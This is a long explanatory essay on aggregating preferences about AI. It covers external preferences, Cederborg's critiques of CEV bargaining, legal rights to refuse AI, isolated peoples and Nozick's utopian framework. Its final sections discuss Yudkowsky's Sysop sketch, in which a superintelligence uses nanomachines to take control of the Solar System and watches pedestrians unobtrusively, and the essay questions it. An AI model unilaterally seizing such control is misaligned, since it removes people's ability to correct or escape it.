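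That may well be a better account of rights, but it leaves Ben with the link when both he and Ann would have preferred Ann to have it. Nozick accepts this as a consequence of respecting rights, and Sen accepted it too in some cases. Sen granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer, but he denied that the Pareto principle holds whatever their reasons. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, added that the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". The two duellists in the earlier example agreed to fight because they were wrong about their chances, whereas Ann and Ben may have all their facts right but each care more about the other's brain than about their own.

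### Leaving external preferences out

Suppose ten people in a town have AI implants, and their neighbours dislike knowing that people with implants live there. Driving the ten out would lower each one's utility by 100 units and raise each neighbour's by 1 unit. If there are more than 1,000 neighbours, driving them out would increase total utility.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the example of a despised minority to attack utilitarianism in this way. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are fantasies, because real bigots don't feel strongly enough to outweigh the suffering they would cause. But as Chang points out, bigots don't need to feel strongly if there are enough of them. Giving the neighbours' dislike a tenth of its normal weight wouldn't solve the problem either, since a town with more than 10,000 neighbours would still drive the ten out.

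The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed ignoring external preferences. In his example, a white applicant to a law school favours excluding black applicants. His preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances, and external if he despises black people. If that contempt counts in the decision, a black applicant's chances depend on what other people think of him as well as on how many others want the place. Dworkin called this "double counting" and thought it violated everyone's right to equal concern and respect.

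H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving out part of what a person wants looks more like undercounting. Chang thinks neither label settles anything, because we can't tell whether someone has been counted twice until we know which of his preferences should count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase "double counting" only to summarise his argument.

Dworkin also had a better argument. Utilitarians weigh everyone's preferences equally because they think people matter equally. A Nazi wants some people's preferences to count for less because of who they are. A utilitarian who helps satisfy that preference is working against the belief that led her to count it. Chang notes that this argument is very broad, since it would also exclude preferences that come from any other rival moral theory, even one as different from Nazism as Rawls's.

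These preferences are also hard to exclude in practice, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights over matters where prejudice is likely to sway the vote, such as speech and sexual relationships. A right to have or refuse an implant could work the same way. The ten people would keep their homes without anyone having to investigate their neighbours' motives.

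Chang thinks Dworkin went too far by ignoring even a person's wishes about her own life when they come from her moral views about others. On Dworkin's view, the pleasure an environmentalist takes in recycling would not count, and a planner would have a reason to make her recycle less. The same would be true of someone who avoids chatbots because she thinks AI companies exploit artists. Chang would count her wish because it concerns only what she herself does. But if, for the same reason, she wanted to stop her neighbour from using a chatbot, Chang would not count that wish.

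Harsanyi at first excluded fewer preferences. He left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but kept the extra concern that people feel for their family and friends. He thought utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". He later adopted Dworkin's view and excluded all external preferences.

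Either exclusion would keep spite out of the normalised totals, but Harsanyi's requires the decider to know people's motives. An office worker who wants to ban memory implants might envy her colleagues, or she might reasonably expect to lose a promotion to one of them. Many people in her position would be unsure of their own motives.

### Fear of what others will do

An opponent of advanced AI who expects it to kill everyone wants other people to stop building it. Her wish concerns her own safety as well as their conduct, so it shouldn't be ignored for looking external. A woman who complains about dynamite in her neighbour's garage has a similar claim, although the dynamite isn't hers. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person's own good never justified using force against him, allowed force to prevent harm to others.

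Dworkin's distinction works in this case if we ask what the opponent wants for herself rather than whose behaviour would have to change. She wants to stay alive, which is clearly a personal preference. How much weight her fear should get depends on the factual question of how likely the catastrophe is.

The limits of personal preferences are harder to define. Dworkin described them as preferences for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, but Chang observes that he never said what a "good" was. Someone who thinks humans shouldn't share the world with cleverer minds could say she wants to enjoy living in a world without them. If that counts as a good, every external preference can be turned into a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only a person's sensory or physical experiences. That reading excludes the objection to cleverer minds from personal preferences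 but still includes the fear of being killed.

An 85-year-old opponent may expect to die before any catastrophe but fear for her grandchildren. If the decider already counts the grandchildren's own wish to live, also counting her wish that they live can fairly be called double counting, because it gives children with devoted grandparents more weight than orphans. But if the decider leaves out children and future people, as elections do, the concern of living adults may be the only way their interests get considered. So it would be risky to exclude altruistic wishes before settling whose own wishes count.

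### Rewarding hostility

Excluding hostile wishes may be necessary even though few people want to hurt strangers. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a powerful AI should have, has shown that some reasonable-looking methods of weighing people's wishes would give those few people enormous power.

He started with a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an extremely capable AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In this version, simulated delegates, one for each person, bargain over what the AI will do. They bargain as if failing to agree would lead the AI to pick one delegate at random and do whatever that delegate wanted, which is called a *random-dictator baseline*.

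The baseline is meant to protect minorities. Without it, 51% of people who agreed on everything could have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if they only mildly wanted to. A human government that tried this would risk a civil war. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) points out that a majority with a powerful AI would face no such risk. Under the baseline, any delegate might become dictator, so the majority has a reason to compromise.

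Unfortunately, so does everyone else. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for all the others. Say that hell is worth −100 to each of its victims, while the best that any other dictator would do for them is worth +1. For these victims, the baseline is worth at most:

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01

An agreement worth 0 is better than that. The 1% can therefore demand that the AI use all the world's resources as they like, if they leave the others unharmed at 0, and the other 99% of delegates should accept.

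If the 1% wanted something ten times worse, worth −1,000, the baseline would fall to −9.01. The rest would then accept an outcome worth −9, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, so people who want to do more harm get to do more. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a case like this, in which a few fanatics want to punish everyone else as heretics. The heretics' delegates vote for a terrible punishment to avoid a small chance of a far worse one.

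A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post pointed out that the same thing can happen in a small group. Five friends are choosing between cake and spanking, and one of them is a sadist. If his choice would be worth −5 to the others, and no one else's choice would be worth more than +1 to them, the baseline is worth at most −0.2 to them. The sadist can then eat all the cake in return for not spanking anyone.

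A rule against threats might restrain the augmentation seekers and opponents who threatened each other with lawsuits and sabotage, because they would have preferred not to fight. But a fanatic's delegate is honestly reporting what the fanatic wants, so the rule might not restrain it.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and agreed that nobody should use this baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. The same page recommends the bargaining method because it gives weight to strong feelings, which makes his concession awkward. A few people who care a great deal about animals could use their influence to protect them from a majority that cares much less, but the same feature also benefits the fanatics.

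The page also describes a possible safeguard, though Yudkowsky designed it for a different problem, that most people might turn out to be selfish. The people who contributed to building the AI could reject the result for the whole population. The AI would then work out a new result, leaving out the parts of each person's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if given complete power. This is close to Harsanyi's idea of admitting a person to the moral community but not all of his personality. The safeguard would probably exclude the fanatics, but it would also give the AI's builders a veto that nobody else has.

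### One good option in a million

Cederborg's 2025 post extends the argument to variance normalisation, which gives everyone's scores the same spread before adding them up.

Suppose the AI has a million options. Bob gives one of them a score of 1 and all the others 0. His scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so after dividing by it, his favourite is about 1,000 points ahead of everything else. A more typical person gives 1 to the half of the options she likes and 0 to the half she dislikes. Her standard deviation is 0.5, so her good options end up only 2 points ahead of her bad ones. Bob can outvote nearly 500 people like her, even if they all dislike his favourite and agree on an alternative.

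Bob could outvote eight billion people if there were about 260 billion billion options. An AI choosing between possible futures would have far more than that, because each small change to a future creates another option. Cederborg concludes that Bob would get whatever he wanted, even if he wanted to hurt people. An opponent of advanced AI who found every future with it equally intolerable could gain the same kind of power if futures without it were a small enough share of the options. Range normalisation would avoid this particular problem, since Bob's favourite would be only 1 point ahead, like anyone else's.

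Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, point out that the flaw in the bargaining method does little harm when the method is used as first intended, to help one person weigh conflicting moral theories. A moral theory could hold that other theories should suffer, but a person torn between theories is unlikely to believe it. When the method is applied to billions of people, however, some of them will certainly want others to suffer.

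Cederborg argues that the bargaining method can't be repaired by letting delegates vote only for outcomes that make nobody worse off, because no such outcomes exist. With billions of people involved, whatever the AI does will be worse for someone, and so will doing nothing.

### Giving Steve a say

In his 2023 post, Cederborg proposed a different fix. The AI would count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. This rule excludes the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before the bargaining starts. If a fanatic who became dictator would then leave the others at 0, the others' baseline could be as high as +0.99, and they would have no reason to give in.

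The rule also fits the case of Ann and Ben quite well. Ben's wish for Ann to have the link doesn't come from concern for her, so it doesn't count unless she approves. She might approve if Ben gave up his own claim in return, which is Gibbard's bargain. If they don't make that bargain, Ben takes the place, as he would on Nozick's view.

In a 2025 post, Cederborg argues that no AI can give people this kind of say and still do what the group wants. He imagines a man called Dave who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would like the AI to change Dave so that he no longer enjoys it, and nobody cares about autonomy as a principle. Doing what the group wants means changing Dave, which the AI wouldn't do if it gave him a real say over wishes about himself. Cederborg therefore thinks designers should stop trying to build an AI that carries out the will of a group, although he doesn't claim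 that giving individuals a say is enough to make an AI safe.

The 2023 rule may not protect Dave, however. Suppose everyone else sincerely believes that cracking his knuckles is bad for him. Their wish to change him then expresses concern for his well-being, so it counts even though he objects. A *paternalist*, someone who wants to override a person's choices for his own good, could use the same loophole to have abstainers augmented. So could an inquisitor who believes that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of "concern", which would presumably rule out the inquisitor, but people can interfere out of concern in the ordinary sense too. Mill would have opposed all of these interventions. A better rule would define Steve's well-being by his own standards, or let him veto even well-meant wishes about himself.

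A veto of that kind would not work for small children. A two-year-old can't approve of anyone's wishes about him, so an AI that required his approval would have to ignore his parents. The original rule handles this case better. It counts a mother's wish to keep her son away from chatbots because she thinks they will stunt his speech, and leaves out a father's wish for his son to have a memory implant because he wants to boast about the boy. But it doesn't help when both parents mean well and disagree, or settle the case of the nurse who wants human teachers for her son's whole class. Her concern for her son covers only him, and the other children may be better off with the AI. The AI should probably count concern without consent only for people who can't yet decide for themselves, and give them more say as they grow up.

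Whether the AI should count the wishes of people who oppose all AI depends on what it means for a preference to be "about" Steve. Suppose Steve is a user. If any wish that would change his life is about him, then the wish of an opponent who simply thinks machine minds are wrong counts only if Steve approves, and he won't. But the users' wish to build the AI would change the opponents' lives too, so if the users want it for their own convenience, the AI can't count their wish either. It would have to answer the existence question after discarding many of the preferences on both sides.

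On the same broad reading, an opponent who fears that AI will kill everyone would still have a say, because she cares about Steve's well-being as well as her own. So would an augmentation seeker who believes that AI will cure Steve's diseases. Their remaining disagreement would be about what the AI will do.

If a wish is about Steve only when it is directed at him in particular, the opponents' objection to machine minds counts again, and so does the users' wish for convenience. The rule would then not change the answer to the existence question. But a fanatic could get around this narrower reading by saying that he has nothing against Steve and only wants a world where all heresy is punished.

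## Can someone who wants no contact with AI be left alone?

The abstainer's position looks the easiest of the four to respect. Helen, a bookkeeper, wants nothing to do with AI but doesn't mind if her neighbours use it. Her wish is about her own life, so the objections to external preferences don't apply to it. But "no contact" can mean at least five things, and some require far more from other people than the rest.

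### Five kinds of contact

At a minimum, Helen could ask never to have to talk to an AI. A law can make companies tell her when she is dealing with a machine and put her through to a person. An AI that phones people could also check a register first, as telemarketers do in countries with do-not-call lists. But an AI can only avoid people it recognises, so Helen would have to add her name and number to the register.

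Someone who wants no contact with AI may also want no AI to judge her when she applies for a loan or a job. A law can require that a human make the decision, but it can't easily control how the human reaches it. For example, a loan officer could formally make the decision by signing off on an AI's score without making a judgment of his own.

Keeping Helen's data out of AI is harder. Even if she uploads nothing, her friends' photographs show her face and her sister's emails describe her divorce. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes similar problems for artists and writers. They can't find every copy of their work online or opt out of every AI system, and opting out achieves nothing once a developer has trained a model on the work. A developer could still stop its model from revealing what it had learned about Helen, which would protect her privacy without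 removing her data.

Fourth, she may not want to depend on services that an AI runs. Her bank may use one to detect fraud, and her electricity company may use one to balance the grid. The company can't run a second grid for one customer, so she would have to go without electricity or join a community that generated its own.

Finally, she may want to live in a world that AI hasn't shaped. Neither a law nor an AI can give her that while other people use AI freely. She is asking for the same thing as opponents of AI, so her request depends on whether AI should exist at all.

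### How other people's choices affect her

Someone who wants no contact with AI can end up using it even if nobody forces her to. Suppose Helen is a bookkeeper who avoids AI, and half the bookkeepers at her firm start using it and finish ten sets of accounts a week instead of six. Her manager then raises everyone's target to nine. Helen is still allowed to work by hand, but she now misses her target every week.

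Courts can add to this pressure. *Il diritto di rifiutare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Da Ros, 2025) cites a 2018 Ontario case in which a judge objected to a lawyer's bill for research and remarked that AI would have significantly reduced the preparation time. Universities may have a similar effect on students. *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (Paris, 2026) complains that AI's supporters in higher education call it inevitable in future jobs while institutions sign multimillion-dollar contracts for it.

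Services staffed by people can disappear without anyone wanting them to. Imagine a bank whose telephone line costs $60,000 a month and serves 20,000 callers, or $3 per caller. If 18,000 of them switch to a chatbot, the cost rises to $30 per caller, so the bank shortens the line's hours or starts charging for it. Some of the remaining 2,000 callers then give up and use the chatbot, which raises the cost per caller again. A real bank would cut staff as calls fell, so the cost per caller would rise more slowly, but it would still rise because somebody has to be on duty.

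Companies may also cut human services that customers still want. In CityNews' *Building trust key as companies pivot to chatbots for customer service* (2025), Mohammed Halabi, who negotiates phone and internet bills for Canadian customers, said he now waits on hold for over an hour on a good day. He blamed telecoms companies for cutting local staff and steering customers towards automated tools. This is one person's account, but the article also cites a survey in which about three-quarters of Canadians preferred to discuss complex or emotional problems with a person, by phone or face to face.

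AI can also affect Helen through politics. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people who leave social media remain subject to its algorithms, because the algorithms influence other people's votes and therefore the laws everyone must obey.

### Competing with augmented people

Augmentation could put even more pressure on people who refuse it. Suppose Raj and Mei, two of Helen's colleagues, want the same promotion, which would give either of them 10 units of utility. Getting a memory implant would reduce either person's utility by 2 units, counting the money, pain and worry. If both or neither get one, each has a 50% chance of the promotion, worth 5 units on average. If only one gets an implant, that person is certain to be promoted.

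| | Mei has no implant | Mei has an implant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Raj has no implant** | Raj 5, Mei 5 | Raj 0, Mei 8 |
| **Raj has an implant** | Raj 8, Mei 0 | Raj 3, Mei 3 |

If Mei has no implant, Raj gets 8 units with one and 5 without. If Mei has one, he gets 3 with one and 0 without. Raj does better with an implant whatever Mei does, and the same is true for Mei, so both get implants and end up with 3 units each. Both would have preferred that neither had one, which would have given them 5 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

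Now suppose Helen is competing with Raj instead, and she would lose 6 units from having an implant because she hates the idea. If Raj had no implant, getting one would leave her with 4 units instead of 5. If he had one, it would leave her with −1 instead of 0. She refuses either way, Raj gets his implant, and she ends up with 0. She has lost the 5 units she could have expected in a world without implants, even though nobody violated her right to refuse. In this game, people with mild objections, who would lose less than 5 units from having an implant, get one anyway, and firm abstainers fall behind.

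An enforceable ban would solve the problem for Raj and Mei, just as drug bans in sport are meant to protect athletes who would rather compete without drugs. But it would also stop people who want better memories for their own sake, and employers might struggle to detect hidden implants.

Another response is to stop dealing with people who gain an unfair advantage. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which people choose AIs and can then refuse to deal with anyone whose AI exposes them to exploitation. Refusing makes sense only if walking away is better than being exploited. If it is, and if cooperating is better still, one stable outcome is that everyone chooses a moral AI and refuses to deal with people who don't, though there are others. The paper isn't about implants, but its condition matters for Helen because walking away could leave her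 without a job if every firm in town expects its bookkeepers to use AI.

In the game, Raj's better memory helps nobody else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that enhancements often do help others, because people who think better also produce more for others to enjoy. Literacy gives a person an advantage over rivals who can't read, but those rivals still benefit from having doctors who can. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, makes a similar distinction between height and health. If everyone grew three inches taller, nobody would gain an advantage, but people would benefit from better health even if everyone else became healthier too.

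Suppose each implant also gives the other competitor 3 units, perhaps because augmented bookkeepers catch errors that would have cost their colleagues their bonuses. Raj and Mei now get 6 units each if both have implants, compared with 5 if neither does, so the race leaves them better off. Helen gets 3 units if Raj has an implant and she doesn't, which is still less than the 5 she would have had if nobody had one. She would gain from Raj's implant only if it gave her more than 5 units.

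So the reply is strong for research and medicine, where one person's discovery can help millions, and weaker for competitions with a fixed number of winners. It also assumes that Helen wants the benefits. She might gladly take a drug that an augmented chemist discovered, or she might consider taking it a form of the contact she wants to avoid.

### What the law gives her

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated loan refusal could qualify, but a song recommendation would not.

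The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Helen may therefore have to accept an automated decision before she can ask for a human to intervene.

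The word "solely" creates a bigger gap. Laukyte (2023) points out in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines* that the right doesn't cover decisions a human makes with the help of automated tools, so a human supervisor may serve only to make the machine's decision look legitimate. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

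The EU is now revising the GDPR. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, because it appeared to drop proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. But the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, would let a company automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have made it.

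Helen's data may also get less protection. In October 2026 the Council agreed that companies should be able to train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). People would keep a right to object, but Helen would first have to find out which companies had her data. The privacy group noyb warns that the change would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, as well as posts they wrote decades ago (The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The proposal isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February.

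Some other laws help people reach a human without letting them avoid machines altogether. From January 2027, a California law will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to offer their Californian customers a simple way to ask for a person. Companies must try in good faith to connect the customer within 15 minutes or arrange a call within one business day, as National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains. But chatbots can answer first, and hospitals and credit bureaus are exempt, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. Customers can't sue under the law itself, because only public prosecutors can enforce it.

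Russia's digital ministry has drafted a broader right to demand service without AI, according to www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact* (2026). In Spain, people can generally choose to deal with public bodies offline. Laukyte notes that this law is meant to include people who lack the skills or equipment to go online, but it can also help Helen.

None of these is a general right to refuse AI. In an article published online in February 2026, Da Ros argues that such a right could develop from existing rights. The article discusses three reasons for refusing AI: to protect the environment from data centres' energy and water use, human dignity in medical care, and freedom of thought. It compares refusing AI with refusing medical treatment and with conscientious objection to military service.

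The EU's AI Act already lets the people who oversee a high-risk system decide not to use it in a particular case. As Da Ros acknowledges, this isn't a general right of refusal. The Act also gives the choice to the overseer, not to someone like Helen, whose application the system is assessing.

Da Ros expects that a right to refuse AI will become more important if courts recognise a "right to AI", meaning a right to receive services that AI has improved. Doctors and lawyers would then have a duty to use it, and some would object. Da Ros argues that a doctor who refuses can still treat patients by ordinary means, so the patients' right to health remains intact. That argument weakens as AI gets better at diagnosis. Unlike a patient who refuses AI for herself, a doctor who refuses it puts other people at risk, and they may want the AI's help. The doctor's right to refuse should therefore probably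 depend on whether the patient can see someone else.

### What opting out costs

A legal right to avoid AI is of little use to someone who would lose too much by exercising it. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) found that some blind and low-vision job seekers avoided AI because they didn't want employers to use it on them. Sighted applicants can avoid AI for the same reason and still use every application system, but some blind applicants can't, because the tools they reject may never have been fully accessible to them. This makes it hard to tell whether they refused the tools or were excluded by them.

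Partial refusal has its own problems. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking on social media but has to leave it on for a taxi app. Giving up her smartphone would stop both apps from tracking her but make it harder to stay in touch with her community. Some critics accuse companies of getting people to use AI features through "dark patterns", designs that trick people into doing things they didn't intend to do (Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI*).

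An essay in The Conversation proposes "AI-free sanctuaries", with a right to opt out of AI in sensitive areas such as education and health, and to have a human make the final decision, without suffering any economic or social disadvantage. A law could stop Helen's bank from charging her extra to speak to a person, but it couldn't ensure that she would never lose a promotion to someone who worked faster with AI. Protecting her from that disadvantage would require limiting what her rivals could do or compensating her for her losses.

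Regulators usually let people opt out or require safeguards against harm, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Safeguards would satisfy someone who avoids AI because it makes biased decisions, but they wouldn't help Helen if she would object even to a perfectly fair AI.

### Peoples who live in isolation

Some governments already protect people who want no contact with the society around them. Dozens of indigenous groups in the Amazon live in isolation, as do the Sentinelese on their island in the Bay of Bengal.

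Brazil's government used to approach isolated groups with gifts such as machetes and pots. Many of the people contacted then died of influenza, measles and other diseases to which they had little immunity. In 1987 the government's indigenous agency, Funai, adopted a policy of not initiating contact unless a group's survival was in danger. Officials watch from a distance and try to keep loggers, miners and missionaries out.

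Peru passed a law in 2006 that protects isolated peoples' choice to remain isolated and provides for reserves. However, the law lets the state exploit natural resources inside a reserve when the state considers this a public necessity, and part of the Camisea gas project is inside a reserve. India bans unauthorised visits to the Sentinelese and patrols the waters around their island. When islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, the authorities didn't prosecute them.

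Brazil protected one man's wish to be left alone. He was the last survivor of his people and lived by himself in the forest for more than 20 years. Officials tried to contact him, and he wounded one with an arrow. They eventually stopped trying, left him tools and seeds, and kept ranchers off about 8,000 hectares until he died in 2022.

Officials can't ask isolated people what they want, because asking would be contact. Instead, they infer a refusal from signs such as arrows, crossed spears on a path, or a camp whose residents fled when outsiders came near. They also consider history, since many isolated groups in the Amazon descend from people who escaped massacres and slavery during the rubber boom a century ago.

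Such inferences can be wrong. The Sentinelese have shot arrows at some visitors, but in 1991 they took coconuts from the hands of an Indian team. The anthropologist Kim Hill has argued that isolated groups mostly stay hidden because they fear outsiders will kill them. If so, some of them might welcome visitors they knew were peaceful and had medicine. A group's behaviour also reveals little about disagreements within it. For example, a teenager who wanted to leave might have no safe way to show it.

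Hill and Robert Walker argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should make carefully planned contact with small isolated populations. They thought that these groups were unlikely to survive in the long term, and that loggers or drug traffickers would reach them anyway, without bringing doctors. A medical team could prepare for the first infections and stay long enough to treat them, so on this view, leaving people alone means letting some of them die of treatable diseases.

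Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples' rights, and many officials with experience of contact opposed it and wanted to keep the loggers out instead. Contact brings the diseases that the doctors would have to treat, and a government may not pay for a medical team for as long as the group needs it. About half of Peru's Nahua people died within a few years after sustained contact began in 1984.

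Brazil's policy lets an isolated group change its mind. In 2014 several young people from one such group near the Peruvian border approached a village. They caught a respiratory infection, and a government medical team treated them. An AI could follow a similar policy with abstainers, never approaching them but helping promptly if they asked.

The dispute over medicine is easier to resolve for abstainers, because someone can ask them what they want instead of inferring it from how they treat visitors. Suppose an AI reviewing old hospital scans spots a tumour in one of Helen's. Telling her would bring AI into her life, but she might die if nobody did. Her doctor could ask in advance whether she wanted an exception for emergencies, much as some Jehovah's Witnesses carry cards that refuse blood transfusions. She could also change her mind later.

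The comparison also fails in ways that make Helen harder to protect. Isolated peoples can feed and house themselves on their own land, so outsiders can leave them alone largely by staying away. Helen lives in a city, needs a bank, a hospital and an employer, and competes for promotions with people who use AI, so an AI that never spoke to her could still change her whole life.

There are also far more people like Helen. A fifth of US adults firmly reject chatbots. Not all of them want to avoid every kind of AI, but keeping human services open for even a small share of them would cost much more than patrolling one island. But human services can be cheaper per call when more people use them. If ten banks each had 2,000 customers who still wanted to phone a person, the banks could share one line, and the cost would fall from $30 a call to $3.

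## Could communities live under different rules about AI?

Sharing a phone line would make it cheaper for Helen to avoid AI, and living among other abstainers might help her more. In a town where all 10,000 residents wanted to keep AI out, the bank would employ people because every customer preferred them. The town could also ban memory implants, so Helen would no longer have to compete with Raj. People who wanted implants could live in another town twenty miles away.

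Nozick proposed something like this for society as a whole in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He started with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and fill it with people, but those people are free to leave and create their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather be in another one that would also last, so everyone else would soon leave a world run by a tyrant.

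Nozick called the practical version a "framework for utopia". People can found any kind of community, join any that will have them, and leave when they like. A community may be much stricter than a free country, for example by banning certain books or making everyone share their income. It needn't exempt members who dislike a rule, because they can leave. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave.

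Nozick thought people were too different for one society to suit them all. Even if one could, he doubted that anybody could design it in advance, any more than a group of cavemen could have. He thought it better to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this framework as a discovery procedure. That suits the question of how involved AI should be in people's lives, because nobody knows yet what it is like to spend fifty years with an AI-linked memory. If some towns try it and others don't, people can compare the results.

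However, AI could make it possible to break one of the rules in Nozick's thought experiment. He ruled out worlds whose creator imagines people whose greatest wish is to live there as his slaves. An ordinary town can't design its residents' wishes, but one with advanced brain implants might be able to. If the implants made people content to stay, the fact that nobody left wouldn't show outsiders whether the town was a good place to live. A central authority would probably have to ban such implants.

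### Guarding the exits

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the central authority a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined a wizard who reveals uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. A united government, UniGov, forbids war between the islands and stops any of them from harming the others with pollution. It also keeps out unwanted media and technology, so nobody may bring televisions to an island that wants to live without modern technology, and presumably the same would go for chatbots.

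UniGov's most important job is protecting children. A child who can't bear the island her parents chose can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. Since younger children may not know that they can leave, UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child also has to take a class from a UniGov representative about the other islands and how to reach them, because a right to leave is little use to a child who thinks there is nowhere else to go. An island that banned chatbots therefore couldn't stop its children from learning that chatbots existed, which some parents would hate.

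Alexander admits that the real world has no empty islands, and that people seldom leave even when they can. Many Americans say they prefer Canada's policies, but very few move there, because they have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are. Nozick noted in 1978 that only about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a commune whose members share property. He took this as a sign that few people want socialism when they have a decent alternative. It may also show that few people will change their whole lives for one principle. Many Americans who firmly reject chatbots would probably stay where they are too.

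Leaving is hardest for people whose community changes its rules after they join. As Nozick pointed out, "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better argument than "If you don't like it here, leave". A town that allowed no AI except chatbots when Helen arrived might vote for AI teachers five years later. Nozick proposed that newcomers sign a contract promising them compensation if the rules changed. The money would help Helen buy a house somewhere else, but she would still have to move away from her friends.

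### An operating system for the Solar System

Alexander's islands need a wizard to set them up. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already given a similar job to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are *uploads*, minds that run on computers instead of brains. They live in "polises", computers that each hold a vast number of people, while a few biological humans remain on Earth. The polises leave each other in peace, which Yudkowsky found hard to believe.

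If each new superintelligence sets up a polis with its own rules, most of them may be decent. But eventually one superintelligence will be an aggressor and take over everyone whom another isn't protecting. Yudkowsky compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Even if only one in a hundred superintelligences were aggressors, the chance of having none among 200 would be about 13%.

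If a polis had perfect defences, its rulers could torture trillions of victims and nobody outside could break in to stop them. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis".

He therefore expected a well-meaning superintelligence to become what he called a *Sysop* (short for "system operator"), a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Communities might still live by their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create another mind and abuse it.

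In his sketch of how this might begin, the AI invents microscopic machines, sweeps the Earth with them and turns itself into the Sysop. It then offers everyone alive a choice, regardless of how much money they have. They can upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System each, since the world had about six billion people at the time, stay on Earth, or stay temporarily while they decide.

Yudkowsky borrowed the word *pedestrians* for people who choose to remain human and use twentieth-century technology. Pedestrians are slow and get wet in the rain, but "you can't just run them over," because they still have rights.

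Even so, he expected the Sysop to keep a presence on Earth, which he hoped would be "utterly unobtrusive". Without it, someone there might start a hell polis, try to absorb the other people who had stayed, or create an AI on a home computer and torment it. A man who hated interference could do whatever he liked with the matter he owned, and would notice the Sysop only if he tried to use some of it to make a laser aimed at someone else's house, because the laser wouldn't work.

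### Can a guard stay away?

This arrangement would satisfy a pedestrian who dislikes interference, but not Helen, who wants the AI to be absent. A hidden AI in her kitchen would go against her wish even if she never noticed it, and hiding it would make the offence worse.

Suppose 5,000 abstainers settle in a valley, and the Sysop promises never to enter it or look inside. If a man locks his daughter in a cellar, the valley's own police may or may not find her, as in any town today. They would be much less likely to find a smuggled computer on which somebody was tormenting simulated people. The Sysop can't both stay away completely and guarantee that nobody in the valley will suffer such things, so the residents have to accept either some risk of abuse or some intrusion by the Sysop.

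One compromise is for the Sysop to guard only the boundary. It could keep out invaders and search travellers for dangerous equipment, while human police dealt with crime inside. The residents would be about as safe from each other as people are now. This would be more reasonable for a farming village than for a city of uploads, because a hell polis takes enormous computing power and the village has none. The villagers are also the people who least want the Sysop to watch them.

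Someone also has to decide what counts as abuse. A later forum post suggests that a group could keep its factory farms on Earth if it ran them without AI's help and didn't spread them into space. A Sysop that gave animals the same protection as people would shut the farms down. The Sysop's bans would apply to every community, including those that moved away to escape other people's rules.

The larger worry is that residents can leave any community but not the AI that acts as the Solar System's operating system. Yudkowsky thought people fear concentrated power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI needn't share this tendency. Even if he was right, a well-meaning AI could be wrong about what people need, and no rival would be strong enough to correct it.

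He didn't want programmers to impose the scheme. If someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, his reason for having a Sysop would disappear. If no single entity could be trusted with power, a friendly AI should favour several independent civilisations instead. He left that judgment to the AI, so people would still have to trust a single AI to make it.

### Separate levels of technology

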